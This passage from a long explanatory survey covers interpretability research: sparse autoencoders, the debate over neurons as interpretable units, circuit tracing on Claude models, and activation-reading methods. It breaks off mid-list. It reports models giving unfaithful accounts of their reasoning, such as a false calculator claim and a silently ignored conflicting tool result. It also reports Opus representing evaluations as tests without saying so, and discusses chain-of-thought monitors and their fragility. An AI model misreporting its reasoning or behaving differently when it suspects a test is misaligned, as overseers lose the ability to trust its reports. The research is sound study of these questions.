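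The features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. An annotator who didn't know which were which scored both on a 14-point scale, using examples from the whole range of activation. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons, which means the annotator couldn't guess what the typical neuron was for. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic script accounted for 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the feature and 98 percent of those that activated it strongly. No neuron did anything similar. When the researchers held the feature at a high value, the model wrote in Arabic script. In 2024 Anthropic used the same method on a full-sized model and found the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

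An awkward result was that larger autoencoders split one feature into several, which the team called feature splitting. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer files as text. One with 4,096 features had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the model has an ideal set of very specific features, which a small autoencoder merely summarises. But there may be no such set, and the list of parts may depend on how many the researcher asks for.

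The penalty can distort the list too. Suppose a model has one direction for French and another for legal text, at right angles to each other. On a French contract, both are active with strength 1, which adds 2 to the penalty. A single feature for "French legal text", pointing halfway between them, can rebuild the same activations with strength √2, which adds only about 1.41. If French contracts are common enough, including the combined feature gives a lower loss, even if the model always handles language and subject separately.

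### Second thoughts at Google DeepMind

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had published some of the best-known sparse autoencoders, reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly on the practical task of detecting harmful requests. The tests included requests worded differently from any in the training examples. A simple probe on the model's raw activations detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even when the wording was unfamiliar. Probes that could only use the autoencoder's features did worse, particularly on unfamiliar wording. The information was in the activations, so the autoencoder must have lost some of it or scattered it over too many features.

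Autoencoders are still useful because they can find things nobody expected, whereas a probe needs labelled examples and so can only find what somebody already thought to look for. The team acknowledged this but made research on autoencoders a lower priority. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team described a wider change from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure whether its work was helping.

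Lewis Smith, a member of the team, had raised a deeper doubt in a 2024 essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith accepted that models represent some features as directions. The strong hypothesis is that models contain nothing else, so a complete list of features and their connections would be a complete explanation. Smith saw little reason to believe this, because a system can also have knowledge built into how it works without representing that knowledge anywhere.

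The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate and would help an opponent predict the program's moves, but no part of the program represented "get the queen out early". The tendency came from everything else the program did. Someone who searched the program for such a part would find nothing, and might wrongly conclude that it had no such tendency.

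Adding features up also poses a problem. A model might represent a rabbit as the sum of directions such as "furry", "small" and "long-eared". Later layers could detect "rabbit" as easily as "furry", so both seem to be features. But an autoencoder has to represent the activations as a sum of features, and a sum that includes both "rabbit" and "furry" includes the "furry" direction twice.

### The case for going back to neurons

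In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons by mistake. Cammarata, who works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire and helped make the original case against neurons, presents this claim as a working hypothesis.

According to Newsroom America (2026), Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the neuron detects one feature, and it seemed to detect two only because researchers named the objects and missed the shape. This is plausible, but people can find something in common between almost any two things. The explanation would be much more convincing if V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars also activated the neuron.

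The example that introduced superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in the same network in 2019. In this circuit, a car feature spreads into a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

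Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalization, in which a neuron's existing detections give rise to new, related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last of these seem unrelated if you look only at the finished neuron, but following its development shows the sensible steps that connect them.

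Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about small networks. If superposition is right, a network with too few neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated things. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with now-standard architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none in the original to 99 to 100 percent in the improved version. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all of them were broadly interpretable. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the small networks, while separate neurons covered particular kinds in the large ones.

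This is the strongest evidence in the essay, because only the architecture changes. It suggests that the mess in InceptionV1 came from that network's architecture. But a classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand categories has far less to represent than a language model, so it could well have enough neurons when a language model doesn't.

Cammarata did a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Its neurons, like those in Open-1B, multiply two numbers, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treated these two poles separately. Roughly 90 percent of the poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

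### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two numbers measure different things, so the fiftyfold difference between them does not show an improvement of that size.

The OpenAI project studied GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on texts that activated it, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other texts. The 1.7 percent are the neurons for which the predictions scored at least 0.7, where 1 is perfect. When the team tested the predictions only on random text, the share dropped to 0.2 percent. The 2026 audit tested whether a pole had one main job, which is a much easier test. A description such as "the Titanic" can be right about a neuron's job and still predict poorly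 how strongly the neuron will activate on each word.

The models have changed too. Cammarata thinks that designers who wanted deep layers to learn better also unintentionally made them easier to interpret. The tools have improved as well, and some of the old ones made neurons look harder to interpret than they were. For example, one tool analyzed only the preceding words, so the Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until someone noticed that it often detects that the word "boat" is about to come next.

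Thresholds probably matter most. The Titanic neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether that counts as one job depends on the auditor's cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on how broadly they define a job. Bricken and colleagues had deliberately scored weak activations along with strong ones, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single job if one looks only at the top examples. Cammarata acknowledges these limits and cautions against relying too heavily on the number. Someone would have to run the same test on GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B to learn how much of the change comes from the models.

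### Do weak activations matter?

An older result suggests that models might depend on weak activations, which would be a reason not to ignore them. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a small percentage of its effect on the output, and that its lower activations often come from quite different inputs.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 10, 2026), tests the question directly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the team removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations on every token, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top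 3 percent and the bottom 3 percent of its range. That is still a much wider band than the handful of top examples that many explanations rely on, so the two findings may be compatible.

The team also traced which neurons drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The paper is more cautious than the essay's title and says some neurons really are polysemantic.

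Its descriptions let a language model distinguish, with 95 percent accuracy, a passage that activates a neuron from random text. This test is fairly easy because random text is seldom about the neuron's subject. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activations with ones simulated from the description. For strong activations, the replacement undid 73 percent of the damage from switching the neuron off that could be undone.

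Other groups were also returning to neurons at about the same time. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders, without the need to train a second network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, although the inputs that activate it make it seem polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

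These neurons have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples.

### More neurons in bigger models

The most detailed technical reply so far is from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, who tested 23 open models where Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within it. In four families of ordinary models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But larger models have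 so many more neurons that the number they needed went up:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

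Goodfire's own figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Its model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left that expert's neurons untouched. When inneratom-ai included them, the share of active neurons that Goodfire's rule keeps rose from about 8 to about 18 percent. A better rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needs to keep 12 percent, which is still sparse but less impressive than 8 percent.

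This is consistent with the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main function, since a model can use many neurons that each have a clear role. inneratom-ai plans to test that claim separately.

### A label for every neuron

Even if Cammarata is right and someone correctly labels every neuron in a large language model, they would have a very good parts list but still wouldn't know how the model works.

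The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token. Reading one label per second would take more than three days without sleep, and the reader would still have to work out how the neurons combine. In the network that adds modulo 113, someone could correctly label all 512 neurons with descriptions such as "active for every eighth number or so" without noticing that together they carry out a trigonometric identity. The labels also leave out the attention heads, which have no neurons of this kind and move all the information between words.

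Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the explanation is spread over many parts. Those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so their labels are still informative.

One researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks about buying or working with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Chris Potts of Stanford, however, considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article of October 19. MIT Technology Review also counted Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center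 and Neel Nanda among the sceptics. Hilton estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work.

Potts's phrase "a hunch" was fairer in October than it is now, since the companion paper contains measurements. Potts's other point, that the hard work of finding out how the parts interact would remain, holds up better. Clean neurons would only spare researchers from training an autoencoder and worrying about what it lost. Cammarata mostly claims that the work on interactions can now begin, and says that the improved InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network that feels mostly understood. Readers who took the title to mean that language models are now understood read too much into it.

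testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different problem. People wanted interpretability largely because models can behave in unexpected ways in situations nobody has tried. Labels come from the texts that researchers ran through the model. If a neuron does something else on a kind of prompt that isn't among those texts, its label will be wrong exactly where people most needed it.

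### Training a model with simpler parts

Researchers can also train a new model whose parts are easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. Anthropic's failed attempts had instead limited how many neurons could be active at once.

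One of the resulting circuits closes quotation marks. Text in Python can go between single or double quotes, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. In an early layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it makes the matching mark more likely. These steps make up the whole circuit, and a person can check every connection in it. On a set of similarly simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

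A weight-sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, so nobody is going to build a leading chatbot this way. The explanation also covers only the new model, not any model that people already use. Gao and colleagues tried to address this limitation by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate between the two models' activations, but those results are preliminary.

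### Dividing up the weights

Autoencoders and neuron labels describe activations, but the weights do the computing. Parameter decomposition instead uses pieces of the weights as its parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied it to an entire small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices. Each of these pieces computes one weighted sum of the incoming numbers and adds a fixed direction to the output in proportion to it. There are endless ways to split a matrix up like this, just as 6 is both 4 + 2 and 5 + 1, so the researchers trained the pieces to meet several conditions:

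- the pieces add up to the original weights;
- the model needs as few of them as possible on any given text;
- removing any combination of the others hardly changes the output;
- each piece is as simple as possible.

The condition about removing any combination is strict. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both has no effect but removing only one does, so both count as needed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the training includes an adversarial search for the most damaging one.

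The method produced about 10,000 pieces that were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many were easy to interpret. Some of the most useful were in the attention layers, where a single piece often spans several heads. One pair, for example, detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Because the pieces are parts of the model's weights, Bushnaq and colleagues could edit them by hand, and they changed part of how the model predicts words for emotions.

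Keeping only the pieces that the method marked as needed still raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had passed after about 12 percent of its training. The "unneeded" pieces can also matter a great deal in the wrong combination. After the opponent had searched for a harmful combination for 20 steps, the difference between the outputs was 0.83 on a standard measure, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a good decomposition wouldn't have to survive every possible attack, but they don't consider this one robust against the longer searches.

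The method is also hard to tune. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a different version, reports that the penalty on the number of active pieces is often too weak or too strong. And the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is nearly 500 times smaller than the one in Cammarata's audit.

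## Tracing how one answer is computed

A list of a model's parts does not show how they combine to produce an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method for finding this out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. In the other paper, Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found the planned rhyme for "grab it". For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the others and the next token.

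### From a prompt to a graph

The researchers first train a transcoder as a substitute for the model's neurons. It reads the input to a feedforward operation and predicts the output from a small number of active features. A sparse autoencoder only rewrites the activations at one point in the model, which doesn't explain how the model computes the activations at the next point. In their variant, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest one they trained for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent.

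Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a rough copy of the original model, called a replacement model. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best copy chose the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. The tests left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 percent confidence.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy. They measure the transcoder's error at each point and add the difference back as an error term. They also reuse the original's attention patterns (the share each head gave to each token) and the scaling factors from the "Norm" step. These corrections guarantee that the copy produces exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence about the mechanism.

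With the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a single multiplication:

effect of A on B = activation of A × weight from A to B

The weight combines all the direct routes from A's output to B's input. The effects on B add up, and B becomes active if the total passes its threshold. Suppose B's threshold is 1. A feature for "ends in 6" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 0.8. A feature for "ends in 9" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.3, so it contributes 0.9. An error term contributes −0.1, which brings the total to 1.6, so B becomes active. Neither feature could have activated it alone.

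Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. To find the important ones, the researchers convert the effects on each part into shares that sum to one, ignoring their signs, and multiply the shares along each path to the output. If A supplies half of B's input and B supplies 40 percent of the output's, that path counts for 0.2. Adding up all of A's paths gives its total influence, and the researchers delete the parts with the least. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report how much of the input to the important parts still came from features that remained in the graph:

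| Parts kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then have to label the features by reading texts that activate them, and group those that do the same job on this prompt. When a smaller model related to Haiku completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers treated the three as one because only the word's first letter mattered here. This step depends on judgement, and the researchers also made mistakes with labels. At first they took a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum that ends in 5.

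The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, since the copy could reach the same output in another way. Lindsey and colleagues test it by changing a group's activations in the original model, usually to the negative of their normal values, and checking whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts. They chose their labels and groups before running these tests. They give most weight to changes in the answer, because the intervention itself guarantees some of the changes inside the model.

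Researchers outside Anthropic can also use the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version for open-weight models, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports that the tool's developers have tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Other researchers have automated the slow work of labelling and grouping features. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by what drives them and what they drive, and has a language model describe each group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gave the feature descriptions to a language model and asked it to group them. By automated measures, the model's groups were as easy to interpret as those people had made. Patel and colleagues then used the model to annotate 1,000 graphs and pick out interesting ones for a person to look at.

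### 36 + 59

Addition is a good test of circuit tracing because researchers can check what a feature does on every sum in a range, instead of guessing from a handful of texts. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a square grid. A diagonal stripe means the feature depends on the sum, and a regular pattern of dots means it depends on the last digits.

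For "calc: 36+59=", one path in the graph estimates the size of the answer. Features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. A second path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. A third path estimates the size a little more precisely, and the last layers combine the outputs of all three paths into 95.

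The combination works because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is closer to the correct answer than to any other number ending in 5. An estimate of 92, for example, is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. The model therefore gets the 9 in the tens place without a separate step for carrying the 1.

Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup table feature, since it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Haiku has many of these, and there is a mathematical reason why it needs a step like this. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Let L be what the left number contributes and R what the right number contributes, with the threshold already subtracted. A feature that detects a sum of 5 must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3:

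L(1) + R(4) > 0

L(2) + R(3) > 0

Adding the two lines and regrouping gives:

[L(1) + R(3)] + [L(2) + R(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A feature therefore can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers, but it can detect one from other features that detect particular pairs.

The interventions mostly fit this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the last-digit path stopped working, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should likewise have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The experiments are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence that we know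 exactly what each feature contributes.

The most convincing evidence comes from text with no plus sign. The same feature for 6 and 9 was active just before the year in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal Polymer. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the correct year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. They don't know how Haiku detects that a citation requires addition.

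### Helices and heuristics

Two other groups had already studied how language models add, and their accounts seem at first to conflict. Nikankin and colleagues analysed individual neurons and described the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron follows a simple rule, such as raising the scores of answers in a certain range or with a certain last digit, and the right answer gets the highest score because it satisfies the most rules. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same rules in Haiku and mapped the connections between them, which they say turns the bag into a graph.

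Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They found that a model stores a number's size along with its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A point that moves steadily forward while going round a circle traces a helix, so they call the whole representation a helix. They propose that the model adds numbers with a version of the clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found in modular addition. For 36 + 59, it would work like this:

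| Circle repeats every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | It is close to 95 |

The largest circle would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the model uses the smaller circles to determine the last digit.

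These accounts mostly describe different parts of the same computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark explain how the model stores numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues explain how neurons use them. A neuron that makes answers ending in 5 more likely could get its information from the circle that repeats every 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark also described some neurons as sums of waves with a threshold, and Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku with similar patterns.

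Some differences remain. Haiku has important features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and waves don't describe these well. Almost none of its features represent the full answer until the last layers, which fits a collection of rules better than a single procedure that computes the sum and then reads it out. But neither earlier group studied Claude, so the models may differ. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important ones could be side effects of how the model stores numbers.

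### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph suggests that Haiku both worked out the state and used a memorised connection between the two cities. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A second path leads from Dallas to "Austin" without going through Texas.

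To test whether Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features made Haiku name other state capitals. When the researchers swapped in places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

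The intermediate step seems to be common on questions like this. Patel and colleagues ran their automated method on 100 two-step prompts about capitals and found a group of features for the unstated step in 97 of them.

### Carrying the 1

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They computed a graph for its answer in that same conversation and found the same features as before, with one path for the sum's size and another for its last digit.

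The explanation gives good reasons why 95 is correct but describes poorly how Haiku computed it. The model learned to explain addition by predicting what people write about it, whereas it learned to add because gradient descent changed its weights in whatever ways made correct sums more probable. Nothing in this training requires the explanation to match the mechanism. The error terms could in principle contain a carrying step, though Haiku's answer of 98 is hard to explain if it was adding column by column.

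In this case the model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. Most current models write out their reasoning first, called a chain of thought, and this can be part of the computation. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a model that has written "6 + 9 = 15" can use the 15 in later steps. But the model also does a lot of unwritten computation between tokens, and it can write steps that have no effect on its answer.

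A model's written reasoning is therefore evidence about its computation, but not a record of it. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of Anthropic's papers by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two cases in which they differed. When researchers asked Haiku to check a proposed answer to a hard problem, its written reasoning supported a wrong solution, and the graph suggested that it had worked backwards from the proposed answer. When it was given no answer to check, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph suggested that it had guessed.

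A model's written reasoning can be useful evidence even when it is imperfect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only the model's actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

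Researchers worry that this evidence could get worse. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. OpenAI reports that its own researchers and others are also concerned that changes in training methods or data, or even continued scaling, could make written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Future models might, for example, solve harder problems without writing out the steps, even if nobody trains them to hide anything.

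A suspicious passage in a model's reasoning is a good reason to investigate. An innocent one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues give a subjective estimate that their graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and they write that even in those they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

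Many of the failures involve attention. Ameisen and colleagues copy the attention patterns from the original model, so their graphs can show what information a head moved but not why. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Researchers had already found that some heads in much smaller models attend to the word that followed the last occurrence of the current one.

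The same problem is more serious with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph began with a feature that marks the correct option and didn't show how the model determined which option was correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that for many prompts like these, their graphs are essentially useless.

Error terms are another obstacle, because they affect other parts of the graph but nobody can trace what produced them. In one example, Haiku refused a request to write malware even though the request's spelling and capitalisation were scrambled. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't tell how the model had recognised the request.

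The graphs also show only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default when it acts as an assistant. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for a familiar name switch them off. If the user asks about "Michael Batkin", a name the researchers made up, the features for being unable to answer stay on and Haiku apologises. A graph for the Jordan question doesn't include the features that were switched off unless somebody adds them. The team found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown names.

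Finally, each graph covers one token on one prompt, and it is hard to tell how far its explanation applies beyond that case. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. A step that looks the same to a person can involve different features each time, so researchers can't explain the model simply by collecting graphs.

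### Translating activations into English

Reading a graph takes time and practice. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method for describing activations in ordinary English. The method, from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), trains two copies of a model. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from those paragraphs alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

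This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this training, reconstruction scored between 0.3 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector and 1 is perfect. Reinforcement learning raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, the team paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

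The team tried the method on the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the results were odd.

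While testing Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492, although the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and they outweighed a feature for the 92 in the tool's answer.

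Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus represents a situation as a test without writing that it is one. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and checked the descriptions. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts had at least one description that referred to a test, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. Among ordinary programming sessions, 4 percent had at least one such description.

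The descriptions are often wrong about details. For a text about Korean history, one description included a chronicle that wasn't in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so the team relies on general themes and on claims that recur over several tokens. The verbalizer is itself a large language model that nobody fully understands, and it may infer things that aren't in the activation. Most importantly, a description covers what the model represents at one point. It could include the answer, 491, but not how the model calculated it.

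### Words the model could write

In July 2026 Anthropic's Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a simpler way to read activations, called the Jacobian lens. They change the vector at one layer slightly and calculate how this would affect the last layer's vector, both at that position and at later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer. To read a vector h, they compute:

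word scores = W × Norm(J × h)

W stands for the model's final weights, which turn a vector into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

They then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer matching the new word 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5, and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the word before it had the answer, and that the swaps didn't work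 just because the direction for "spider" contained some "8".

These word directions account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations, but they seem to matter far more than that share suggests. On 90 two-step questions, the team represented the intermediate concept in another way and split that representation into the part the lens could read and a much larger remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer 61 percent of the time. Swapping the remainder changed it 28 percent of the time, and 6 percent when the team stopped the swap from affecting the readable part.

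In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic report that removing the most active word directions left Claude fluent and able to answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but reduced its multi-step reasoning to almost nothing. They compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and their questions prompted some of the revisions to the study.

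The lens can follow a calculation with several steps. When Opus 4.5 worked on "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the top entry in the lens's list was first 21, then 42 in later layers, and 49 only at the end. These results are in the right order, but they don't explain how the model adds 4 and 17, the kind of question that the graph for 36 + 59 partly answered. The lens was also weak on numbers. When the team swapped number words in simple questions, the answers often didn't change, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens doesn't capture how it represents them. The basic lens also covers only words that are a single token.

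A word on the list may also have no role in the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared on the list about equally often whatever the task. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model gave French as the language of the passage and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage with the same swap, it still wrote in Spanish.

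## Checking whether an explanation is true

Someone who saw "Spanish" on the lens's list would have been wrong to conclude that it made Claude continue the passage in Spanish. Researchers have several ways to catch such mistakes, and a good explanation should survive all of these tests:

1. Remove the part. If it does what the explanation claims, the model should do worse without it.
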